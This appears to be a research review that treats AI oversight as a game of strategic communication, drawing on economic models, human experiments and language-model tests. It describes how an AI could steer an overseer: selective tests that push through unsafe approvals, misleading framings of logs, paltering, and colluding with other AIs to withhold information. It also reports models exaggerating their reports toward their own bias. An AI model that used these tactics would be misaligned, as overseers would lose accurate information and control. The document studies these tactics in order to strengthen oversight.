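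In practice, patients fall into subgroups that the designer already knows something about. Fudenberg and Liang show that, as a hostile AI becomes more likely, the designer should switch from trust to hedging first in the subgroups where the share of patients who need treatment is furthest from 50%. In their example, 65% of patients need treatment in one subgroup and 52% in the other. The designer should hedge in the 65% subgroup once the probability of a hostile AI exceeds 12.5%, but in the 52% subgroup only once it exceeds about 48%. Hedging in the 52% subgroup means letting the AI influence only 4% of its patients, which gives up almost all of the AI's potential benefit there.

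The designer can do better with some knowledge of how informative an attribute could be. For populations where at most a third of patients need treatment, Fudenberg and Liang recommend attributes that might prove that a rare group needs treatment but can't prove that anyone doesn't need it. Suppose 30% need treatment and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or hostile. The best attribute picks out about 16% of patients. All of them need treatment in the best case, and about 16% of them still do in the worst case, because the attribute can't rule out need. The possible gain is 0.16 and the possible loss is 0.11, so the AI is worth using despite the even odds that it is hostile. With an attribute that might rule out need, the gain and loss would be equal.

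For an overseer of software changes, this would mean giving the AI facts that could occasionally establish that a change is safe, and withholding facts it could use to distinguish among the other changes. This cautious policy loses much of what an aligned AI could contribute. The model also assumes that the AI is either fully aligned or fully hostile, and that the designer decides only once. It may make sense to give a partly aligned AI, like the adviser with a small bias, more information than the model suggests.

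### When the AI decides whether to ask

Oversight can fail even when the AI and the overseer share a goal, as Tong (2026) shows in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*. In this game, the AI knows how good its proposed action is, and the human knows how much each possible outcome matters to her. The AI chooses whether to ask before acting. If it asks, the human can trust it or step in; otherwise, she can't stop it.

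In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item at high speed. The operator thinks this has a 70% chance of being safe, with an average value of 430, and a 30% chance of being hazardous, with an average value of −840. She expects a gain of 49, so she would let the robot go ahead. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so if the operator would ignore the request, the robot has no reason to make it. It then goes ahead, and the load probably falls.

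The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the action is hazardous, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know how much she minds such accidents, but asking is worthwhile if there is at least a 12% chance that she would want to stop. In the example, where that chance is 50%, this shared understanding is worth 96 per decision on average.

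Without it, the operator would step in only if she already thought a hazard was more than 34% likely. Tong calls the cases below this level, where asking would still be worthwhile, a "slab" of avoidable harm.

Experience can remove the problem. A hazardous retrieval causes an obvious accident 90% of the time and a safe one never does, so the operator will probably learn the truth after the first accident. The robot could also ask even though the operator will ignore the request this time, if she will take it into account from the next round on. Tong finds that asking is better than always going ahead if the operator is likely enough to mind accidents. That probability must be slightly higher than 12%, because the benefit comes later.

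Permission requests lose their value as warnings if the AI also asks about safe actions. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, so a prompt is weak evidence of danger. If the agent asked only when it had found a problem, users would have more reason to look closely. But this works only if the AI wants the overseer to stop harmful actions. An AI that wanted approval for everything would never ask, so its overseer would still have to require permission for any action that could do serious harm.

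## Does consulting several AIs help?

An overseer who doubts one AI can ask a second about the same request. Whether this helps depends on the two AIs' preferences and whether they can commit to a reporting rule. In the approval case, the overseer makes 70 correct decisions per 100 requests without advice. The table shows how many the overseer makes in equilibrium when advised by AIs that know which requests are safe. A range means there are several equilibria. The disclosure column uses the earlier example with ten kinds of request.

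| AIs consulted | Cheap talk | Verifiable disclosure | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that wants approval | 70 | 70 to 100 | 70 |
| Two that want approval | 70 to 100 | 70 to 100 | 70 to 100 |
| One that wants approval and one that wants refusal | 70 | 100 | 100 |

### Punishing disagreement

Suppose two AIs want every request approved, and neither can commit to a reporting policy in advance. The overseer approves a request only if both AIs call it safe. If one AI reports honestly, the other can't gain by lying, because calling an unsafe request safe won't get it approved, and calling a safe request unsafe will get it refused. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium in which the overseer gets every decision right, even though they would learn nothing from consulting either AI alone.

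In what Wolitzky calls "shooting the senders", the receiver responds to any disagreement between the senders with an action they both dislike. The receiver can't commit either, so the action must be one the receiver would choose under some belief about the state.

The method also works for two AIs that advise on computing budgets and both want budgets that are too large. The overseer follows the lower report. An AI that reports more than the other changes nothing, and one that reports less gets a budget even further below what it wants. If both have a bias of 0.12, the overseer's loss falls from 0.0352 with one adviser to zero.

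No such response exists when one AI wants approval and the other wants refusal. If the overseer refuses whenever they disagree, the second AI will call safe requests unsafe. If the overseer approves instead, the first will call unsafe requests safe. Because one AI's gain is always the other's loss, and the stakes are the same whether or not the request is safe, the overseer would in equilibrium approve safe and unsafe requests equally often, and would do better to refuse them all.

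Even when two AIs want the same thing, small errors may stop them from reporting honestly. If each occasionally misjudges a request, an AI that sees an unsafe request gains by calling it safe, because the other AI may have mistakenly called it safe too. Both AIs then call everything safe, and the overseer ignores their reports.

Rare errors also undermine the rule of following the lower budget report. If two reports differ and each AI is equally likely to have made the mistake, the sensible budget is halfway between them. An AI with a bias of 0.12 can then report 0.24 too much and usually get exactly the budget it wants. Wolitzky reports that no fully revealing equilibrium survives this kind of error when the state is a single number and the biases are large enough. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) requires equilibria to withstand a broad class of beliefs about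 such errors. The senders then reveal only which interval the state lies in, as a single sender does, and the receiver does best to consult senders with small, opposite biases.

### Asking each AI about the right thing

Biased advisers can be more useful when the decision has several parts. Suppose each job needs computing power and storage. One AI wants too much of both, by equal amounts, and another wants too much computing power only. The overseer asks the first AI how much computing power the job needs and the second how much computing power and storage it needs in total, then allocates the difference as storage.

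If the first AI inflates its figure, the job gets more computing power but loses the same amount of storage, which leaves that AI worse off overall. If the second AI inflates the total, the job gets only more storage, which that AI does not want. Both AIs therefore tell the truth, however large their biases.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that full revelation of this kind is possible for almost any pair of biases. With squared losses, it requires only that the biases don't lie along the same line. Each sender's report moves the decision only at right angles to that sender's bias, where the sender and the overseer agree. If the state can take any value, every pair of reports is consistent with some state, so the overseer never has to punish a contradiction.

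Real budgets have limits, which can bring contradictions back. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, describe a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker asks the right-wing analyst about education and the left-wing analyst about the military. But if the right-wing analyst says education needs 60% of the budget and the left-wing analyst says the military needs 50%, they can't both be right, because the total exceeds the budget.

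The policymaker could deter both analysts from lying by spending everything on healthcare whenever their reports contradict each other. This works because that budget is a corner of the set of possible budgets and is the worst outcome in the direction of both biases. A set with a smooth edge, such as a disc, has no such corner. If the possible states fill a disc and at least one bias is larger than the disc's radius, full revelation is possible only if the biases point in the same direction.

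Spending everything on healthcare is also an extreme reaction to what might be a small mistake. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore consider equilibria in which nearly identical observations lead to nearly the same decision. In a two-dimensional set with a smooth edge, biases of any size then make full revelation impossible unless they point the same way. Under mild conditions, some information still gets through as long as the biases aren't exactly opposite. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) finds that full revelation, where possible, can remain possible even when the receiver is uncertain about the biases.

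### Opposed AIs that can commit

With commitment, the opposed AIs are the ones that help. The best test for the AI that wants approval passes 30 safe requests and 30 unsafe ones, and the overseer approves all 60. The AI that wants refusal can add a test that proves one of the safe requests safe. The overseer then approves only that request and refuses the other 59, because just 29 of them, less than half, are safe.

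The first AI can respond by exposing one of the unsafe requests, which leaves 29 safe and 29 unsafe, and the overseer approves those 58 again. The second AI then proves another request safe, and so on. Neither AI can stop until the overseer knows which requests are safe, approves those 30 and makes no mistakes. Either AI alone would leave the overseer with 70 correct decisions, and the one that wants refusal would do so by saying nothing.

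Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in persuasion* gives a general condition under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones. Each sender must be able to bring about any more informative result by itself, whatever the others reveal. Suppose colluding senders, who maximise their combined payoff, would reveal more than competing senders do. At least one sender would then be better off if the extra information were revealed, and could reveal it alone. So the competing senders can't have been in equilibrium.

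Even when the condition holds, competition may add no information. When two AIs both want approval, the test with 60 approvals remains an equilibrium because neither AI gains by revealing more. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, since neither AI can take back what the other has revealed, but both prefer the test with 60 approvals.

The condition fails if the AIs' tests must have independent errors, because an AI then can't add detail only about the requests its rival has passed. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, examine the assumptions behind Gentzkow and Kamenica's result and give an example in which adding a sender with an independent signal reduces the information revealed. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, cite a more encouraging result by Ravindran and Cui, that independent signals still lead to full revelation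 if the senders' payoffs always sum to zero and they have enough messages. Collina and colleagues point out that this requires the best action to be different in every state, as it is in the approval case.

The order of consultation can matter too. Li and Norman find in *Sequential persuasion* that asking senders in turn never produces a more informative equilibrium than asking them all at once. If the overseer does ask in turn, adding a sender who goes first can't reduce the information revealed.

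Each AI may also know only about its own proposal. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, study similar senders who compete to be chosen. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, and approaches full disclosure as that number goes to infinity.

Opposed AIs also help under verifiable disclosure. In the example with ten kinds of request, one AI can win approval for three unsafe kinds by grouping them with the safe ones. A second AI that wants refusal would prove that those three kinds are unsafe. Irving and others proposed a similar method in 2018, called debate, in which two AIs argue and a person picks the winner. They hoped honesty would win because refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

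### When the AIs' aims average out

Most AIs will fall somewhere between exact opponents and exact copies of one another. Collina and colleagues show that the overseer can do well if a weighted mix of the AIs' aims comes close to the overseer's own.

Suppose three AIs advise on software designs and the overseer cares only about quality. Each AI values quality as much as the overseer does, but also cares how much computing power a design uses and how much data it collects. We can plot each AI as a point whose first coordinate is the value it puts on using computing power and whose second is the value it puts on collecting data. The overseer is at (0, 0), and the AIs are at (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

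These three points are the corners of a triangle, called their *convex hull*, and the overseer is inside it. Adding half of the first AI's payoff to a quarter of each of the others' cancels the computing power terms (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0) and the data terms (1/4 − 1/4 = 0), leaving only quality. If the first AI were at (−1, 0) instead, all three would undervalue computing power, and no mix of their payoffs would match the overseer's aims.

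The match can be approximate. With all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, let ε be the largest gap, across all actions and states, between the mix and the overseer's payoff, after allowing for a constant difference. Collina and colleagues prove that the overseer's expected payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI would provide.

The proof is based on what would happen if one AI switched to telling the overseer everything needed to find the best action. The overseer would then take that action, whichever AI had switched. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so each does at least as well as it would if the overseer were fully informed. Any weighted mix of their payoffs is therefore also at least as high as it would be with a fully informed overseer. So is the overseer's own payoff, up to the error of 2ε, even if the overseer doesn't know the weights.

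This version of the theorem makes several assumptions:

- The AIs all have the same information and commit to their conversation rules.
- The overseer knows those rules, draws the right conclusions from every conversation and responds as well as possible.
- An aligned AI could lead the overseer to the exact best action.

A second version covers an overseer who reports their beliefs honestly and sometimes chooses a slightly worse action. An aligned AI then only has to convey roughly how good each action is. However, the guarantee is weak for conversations of realistic length. With two actions and a 1% chance of failure, it takes about 600 trillion rounds to bring just one of the formula's error terms down to 0.1.

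In a third version, the overseer evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the best one. This version doesn't need the assumption about what an aligned AI could convey. If the overseer were doing badly, at least one AI would prefer the decisions that follow from aligned advice, and it could get itself chosen by offering that advice.

The convex hull condition is sufficient but not necessary for full revelation. If one AI always wants approval and another always wants refusal, no mix of their payoffs depends on whether a request is safe, so they don't meet the condition. With commitment, they still reveal everything. If each also gave a little weight to the overseer's payoff, their opposing aims would cancel in an equal mix and the condition would hold exactly. The same small weight in a single AI changes nothing.

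But consulting several AIs helps only if they respond to one another. In an example from Collina and colleagues, two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's and defence lawyer's payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default. The defence lawyer commissions a test that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge sees both signals but is right only two-thirds of the time, no more often than without advice. An overseer may be in the same position if the AIs they consult were trained without regard to their rivals.

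### What the experiments measured

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a mix of models comes closer to a target than the best single model. For one target, they had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would. They created 100 imperfect versions of this rater by rewording its instructions. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. When the target was people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1.

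A simple average did poorly, and it did worse than the best single version on films. The best mixes used only about 18 of the 100 versions for ethics and 26 for films. In a third test, on American opinion surveys, mixes of up to nine language models matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did.

These tests support the idea that a good mix often exists, but they measured average error, whereas the theorem depends on the largest error. None of the models was trying to influence anyone.

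The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six AIs, in which the overseer picks one as its adviser. Even in the worst equilibrium, the overseer did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. In most of the games, adding a second AI significantly improved the overseer's result.

### Shared bias and collusion

One reason to expect a good mix is that developers aim to serve the user's interests and err in different directions. Collina and colleagues calculate that if these errors were independent and averaged zero, 254 AIs would be enough in a case with two actions and two states. With that many, there is a 95% chance that the plain average of the AIs' payoffs is within 0.1 of the user's payoff for every combination of action and state.

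Consulting more AIs doesn't remove an error they all share. Developers use overlapping data and similar training methods, so their models may well share some errors. If training on ratings rewards one model for hiding its mistakes, it may do the same to others. In the software example, this would put all the AIs' preferences on the same side of the overseer's, and adding more AIs with preferences on that side wouldn't help.

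The theorem also assumes that each AI acts for itself. If the three AIs in that example agreed to maximise the plain sum of their payoffs, they would behave like a single AI at (−1/3, 0), which undervalues computing power. Opposed AIs can collude too if one cares more than the other. Suppose one gains 1 from each approval and the other loses only 0.5. Moving from full disclosure to the test with 60 approvals raises the first AI's payoff by 30 and lowers the second's by 15. The first could offer the second something worth 20 on another decision, and both would be better off.

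When several AIs agree to limit what they tell an overseer, an AI outside the agreement can still break it if it has the same information and would gain from revealing more. The overseer therefore has some protection if at least one AI with different aims can't communicate with the others.

### Will the AIs find the equilibrium?

Hossain and colleagues prove that computing a sender's best response to its rivals is NP-hard, even with two senders, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Finding a close approximation is also NP-hard. Finding an equilibrium is hard in general too, even with two senders, two states and four actions, if the senders have many possible messages and the receiver is sometimes indifferent between actions.

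Full revelation is an easy equilibrium to describe when each state has one best action. Hossain and colleagues show that the senders can achieve it with small vocabularies. For example, five AIs with two possible messages each can together identify the best of 16 actions, using a code that no single AI can corrupt. But other equilibria may exist, and the senders may prefer them.

Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to search for *local* equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change to its signal. On randomly generated problems with two or four senders, these equilibria typically gave the senders higher payoffs than full revelation did.

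The proof of Collina and colleagues' guarantee relies on an AI being able to switch all the way to aligned advice. If developers adjust their models in small steps, none may try such a large change, and the AIs could settle in a local equilibrium that serves the overseer badly. The opposed AIs in the approval case don't have this problem, because each gains by revealing one more request at a time.

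Collina and colleagues add that models without commitment may become more relevant as AI agents retain more between interactions. If such a model applied, the overseer in the approval case would no longer benefit from consulting two opposed AIs, unless the AIs could prove their claims.

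## Do people respond as the models predict?

The 60% limit in the approval case holds for an overseer who applies Bayes' rule and understands why the AI sent each message. Economists test assumptions like these by paying volunteers to play the sender and the receiver. People in these experiments mostly respond to incentives in the direction theory predicts. But many receivers trust messages too much and infer too little from a sender's silence, and both mistakes make them easier to steer.

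### More honesty than theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. The sender learned a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded it by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. With a bias of 0.5, the numbers are too far apart for the sender to gain by exaggerating, so the sender can be fully honest in equilibrium. With a bias of 2, the sender can credibly reveal only whether the number is 1. With a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages reveal nothing about the number.

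As predicted, less information reached receivers when the sender's bias was larger. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied more on their messages, than in the most informative equilibrium. Average earnings on both sides were still very close to the predictions.

Receivers therefore lost little by trusting the senders they met. But a sender who is less honest than the rest can exploit that trust. Suppose that, in the approval case, four senders in seven always tell the truth and the other three call every request safe. If each sends 100 requests, the honest senders call 120 requests safe and the others call 300 safe. Of these 420 requests, 210 are safe, so an overseer who can't tell the senders apart is willing to approve all 420. The average is 60 approvals per sender, which is the usual limit, but each dishonest sender gets 100. Overcommunication therefore reduces how much honest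 senders steer the overseer, but could let a strategic AI among them steer more.

### Senders who overlook their own commitment

Fréchette and colleagues ran the game described earlier, in which the sender announces a reporting rule and may get a chance to revise it. The state was the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones, so the prior probability of red was 1/3. The receiver earned money for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned money if the guess was red. With this prior and these payoffs, the game closely resembles the approval case. The announced rule was binding with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%.

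In theory, stronger commitment makes senders more informative when they can say anything, and less informative when they can only tell the truth or stay silent. With full commitment, senders should be equally informative in both cases. Volunteers in an experiment by Fréchette and colleagues responded to commitment in the predicted directions, but a gap between the two cases remained. Some senders revealed too much when the receiver could verify their messages and too little when the receiver couldn't, which the researchers call commitment blindness.

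A sender who makes this mistake steers the receiver less. In the approval case, an AI that ignored its ability to commit would get 30 approvals or none, instead of the 60 it could have had. But the people who made this mistake were acting as senders, and an AI trained on how often it wins approval might not make it.

Frechette (2017) reports that senders give more information to a more demanding receiver. The supplement to *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022) describes an extra treatment in which the experimenters raised how probable red had to be for guessing red to be worthwhile. The finding matches the approval case, where a higher threshold makes the AI choose a stricter test.

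### Silence that receivers don't question

The argument that silence reveals bad news depends on receivers expecting the worst when the sender says nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave the sender a secret whole number from 1 to 5, which the sender could report truthfully or withhold. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one.

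Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to guess, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld a number.

An AI can steer an overseer more when the overseer isn't sceptical enough. In the earlier example of plans with a quality from 1 to 4, an overseer who inferred nothing from silence granted an average budget of 3 instead of 2.5. A partly sceptical overseer who granted 2.1 after silence would still grant 2.8 on average.

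In the approval case, scepticism matters only when the overseer would approve by default, because one who would refuse by default already rejects any request that comes without proof. Feedback might make overseers more sceptical, but only if someone later discovers what the AI left out.

### Overseers with the wrong prior

In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016), Alonso and Câmara study a sender and a receiver who know that they disagree about how likely each state is. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and neither changes their prior because of the disagreement. The receiver's posteriors are guaranteed to average to the receiver's prior only if that prior matches how often each state occurs.

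Suppose the overseer believes that 30% of requests are safe, but the true figure is 10% and the AI knows it. The AI uses its usual test, which passes every safe request and 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones. The overseer approves about 49 requests per 100, of which only 10 are safe. An overseer who knew the true figure would never approve more than 20. The mistaken overseer makes 61 correct decisions, whereas refusing every request would have made 90 decisions correct.

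Disagreement also weakens the earlier remedy of letting the overseer choose any level of access. If the AI's payoff is proportional to its access, an AI that shares the overseer's prior can't expect to gain from any signal, but one that is more confident of safety than the overseer expects to gain by disclosing everything. Alonso and Câmara show that with three or more states, a sender whose prior differs from the receiver's can almost always find a signal it expects to gain from.

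### Overseers who update incorrectly

Other receivers start from the right prior but make systematic errors when they revise it. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) studies receivers whose posterior is a fixed distortion of the correct one. Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph still gives the sender's best signal if the horizontal axis shows the correct posterior and the height shows the sender's payoff from what the receiver actually does.

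The table applies this method to four overseers in the approval case. The last one gives the prior too little weight, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. The correct odds of safety before any test are 3 to 7, but this overseer takes their square root before combining them with a test result.

| How the overseer responds to a test result | Correct probability of safety at which they approve | Highest approval rate | Correct decisions per 100 |
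|---|---|---|---|
| Applies Bayes' rule | 0.5 | 60% | 70 |
| Moves half as far as they should | 0.7 | 42.9% | 87 |
| Moves one and a half times as far as they should | 0.43 | 69.2% | 61 |
| Gives the prior too little weight | 0.40 | 75.8% | 54 |

An overseer who updates sluggishly benefits from the mistake, because the AI must offer stronger evidence to get approval. The last two overseers would do better to ignore the AI and refuse everything, which gives 70 correct decisions. Psychologists have found both sluggish updating and base-rate neglect, so it isn't obvious which way a particular overseer will err.

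### Supplying an interpretation

An AI may also influence an overseer who already has all the facts, by telling them what the facts mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) model this in *Using Models to Persuade*. The receiver has some data and a default view of how likely the data would be in each state. The sender proposes another view. If the data are more likely under the new view than under the default, the receiver adopts it and applies Bayes' rule as though it were true.

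Suppose every request leaves either a quiet or a busy log, which the overseer can read. Safe requests leave a quiet log 60% of the time and unsafe ones 40% of the time, and the overseer's default view has these percentages right. If the prior probability that a request is safe is 0.3, it rises to 0.39 after a quiet log and falls to 0.22 after a busy one, so the overseer refuses the request in either case.

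After a quiet log, the AI says that safe requests always leave quiet logs and that only 25% of unsafe ones do. If so, the probability of a quiet log is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. Under the default view it is 0.46, so the AI's explanation fits the log slightly better and the overseer adopts it. The overseer then calculates the probability that the request is safe as 0.3/0.475, or about 0.63, and approves it.

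After a busy log, the AI explains that safe requests always leave busy logs and that only 35% of unsafe ones do. Under this explanation, the probability of a busy log is 0.545, compared with 0.54 by default. The probability that the request is safe becomes 0.55, and the overseer approves again.

The AI gets 100 approvals per 100 requests, above the Bayesian limit of 60, without misreporting any logs. Its two explanations contradict each other, but the overseer hears only one for each request and doesn't ask what the AI would have said about the other kind of log. The explanations are also false as statements about how often each log occurs. Whether the AI is lying depends on how it words them, because a suggestion about how to read a log may contain no claim that anyone could check.

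An interpretation that fits the data at least as well as the default view can raise the probability of safety to at most the prior probability of safety divided by the probability of the data under the default view. For the quiet log, that limit is 0.3/0.46, or about 0.65. The limit is higher when the data is less likely under the default view. A long, detailed log is very unlikely under almost any default view, so giving the overseer more to read may make this kind of steering easier.

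Requiring the AI to explain how it will interpret the logs before it sees them would remove its advantage in this example. Under any single interpretation, the two posteriors average to 0.3 when weighted by the probability it gives each kind of log, so at least one kind must lead to refusal. A rival AI could also help by saying that every request, safe or not, leaves a log like this one. That explanation fits the data perfectly, so the overseer adopts it, returns to a probability of 0.3 and refuses. This protects the overseer from the first AI but also discards any useful information in the log. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to produce explanations that fit the data so closely that receivers learn nothing from it.

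### Is good persuasion hard to find?

An AI that persuades by selecting true facts has to find a selection that works. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) models this as the problem of finding, in a list of true facts, some that together raise the probability of a chosen conclusion above a threshold. The receiver in the model updates on the facts presented without considering why the sender chose them. Wojtowicz argues that the problem is NP-complete, so a selection that works is easy to check but can be very hard to find.

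Selecting facts is difficult because they interact. Suppose 30 of 100 programs are safe. Six of the safe ones and 24 of the unsafe ones delete old backups, so learning that a program does this lowers the probability that it is safe from 30% to 20%. Suppose the same is true of running with administrator rights. But if programs that do both are usually routine maintenance jobs, six safe programs and only four unsafe ones may do both, which gives a probability of 60%. An AI that tried the facts one at a time would discard both. With 40 facts, there are about a trillion possible selections.

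Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found an error in Wojtowicz's proof. The proof relied on a threshold of 1, where the problem is easy. If some selection of facts makes the conclusion certain, it stays certain when more true facts are added, so the sender can present everything. Grastien gives a new proof that the problem is NP-hard for thresholds in general.

NP-hardness offers overseers little protection from an able AI, because it concerns the worst cases and an AI only needs a selection that works on the request in front of it. The AI can also try many selections on a simulated reader before showing one to the overseer. In the approval case, a short formula gives the best test, so the AI doesn't face this problem.

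Wojtowicz uses the result to argue that people accept others' arguments even when all the information is public because checking an argument is much easier than constructing one. Even an overseer who has all the facts may be unable to find the ones that would show why the AI's selection is misleading. This difficulty favours the AI if it has far more computing power to search with.

### How far AI moves people

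Researchers have measured how AI persuasion affects the opinions, mostly political, of thousands of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again.

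Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching against the AI didn't significantly improve the debaters. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

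The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

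A rational receiver would not respond this way to a one-sided adviser, because favourable facts prove little when the adviser has picked them, as with the two passes the AI chose from ten checks in the earlier example. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether each extra claim adds to the effect or whether people take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

### How much can accurate facts do?

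*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring steering by accurate, selected facts. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The experimenters then randomly assigned a version of GPT-4o to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

When the AI was free to invent evidence, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. In a further experiment, the AI was told to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before, but arguing for them raised belief by only 4.55 points, 38% of the earlier effect.

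Part of the drop occurred because the AI failed to argue for the theory in 15% of these conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. When it followed instructions, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that it used *paltering*, misleading people with true statements, for example by leaving out context or placing facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion.

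Both percentages are approximate, because the experiments used separate samples and about 6% of the claims the AI made for the theories under the accuracy rule were still clearly false. But the results suggest that a ban on false statements removes between a third and two-thirds of an AI's power to promote a false belief.

### Knowing what the AI wants

In most of the models, the receiver also knows the sender's aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how this knowledge affects persuasion by having 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. Support rose by only 6.3 points in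 a third group, who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

Halving the effect is a large gain for one notice, although people may pay less attention to it if they see it repeatedly. A more general warning may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may give selective information. But the people who read the chatbot's instructions knew its bias about as well as anyone could, and the chatbot still moved them by 6.3 points.

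In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds. One was better in every respect, so a fully rational person would never pick the other, whatever a chatbot said. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The effect was just as large when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. This task is closer to an overseer's than forming a political opinion is, because it has a right answer.

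### From experiments to overseers

Most of the AI's effect on opinions fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer's approval takes effect at once, and a later change of mind may not undo it.

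People outside experiments also don't usually sit through an argument with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

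The covert result is reassuring about politics but less so about oversight. The chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas an AI that asks for approval raises the subject itself every time, and the overseer has to respond.

None of these trials tested trained overseers on decisions they make in their jobs. The participants were mostly online volunteers with little at stake, and they seldom found out whether they had been right. Overseers may know their subject better, can demand evidence and sometimes see the results of what they approve. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI still had an advantage over human persuaders with people who knew more about the issue, though it was smaller, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

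## Do language models steer in these ways?

Several research groups have tested language models in the role of sender. Some experiments show what a model can do when asked to be strategic, some show what it does without being asked, and others show which habits training rewards. These results should be considered separately because a model may be able to steer well but seldom do so.

### What models say when nobody asks for strategy

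Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk game. Each prompt gave the model the state, a number between 0 and 1 with six decimal places, along with the model's bias and usually both sides' payoffs. The model wrote one short message to the receiver. The researchers used five levels of bias and 200 states. They registered a plan to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, and later added four models that reason at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They collected 39,569 messages in total.

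The researchers fitted a statistical rule that predicts the state from a model's messages and used its prediction as the receiver's action, so no person or model played the receiver. They scored how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation.

| Bias | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
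| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As the theory predicts, the models revealed less when their bias was larger, but at a bias of 0.12 they still scored about 4.5 times as high as the equilibrium. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its messages.

The models typically sent a number equal to the state plus their bias, and rarely made their messages vague. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they reported a state of 0.5 as "0.62". This exaggeration gains the model nothing if the receiver has learned the habit and subtracts 0.12 to recover the state. But a receiver who takes the number literally chooses an action that is 0.12 too high, which gives the model its highest payoff.

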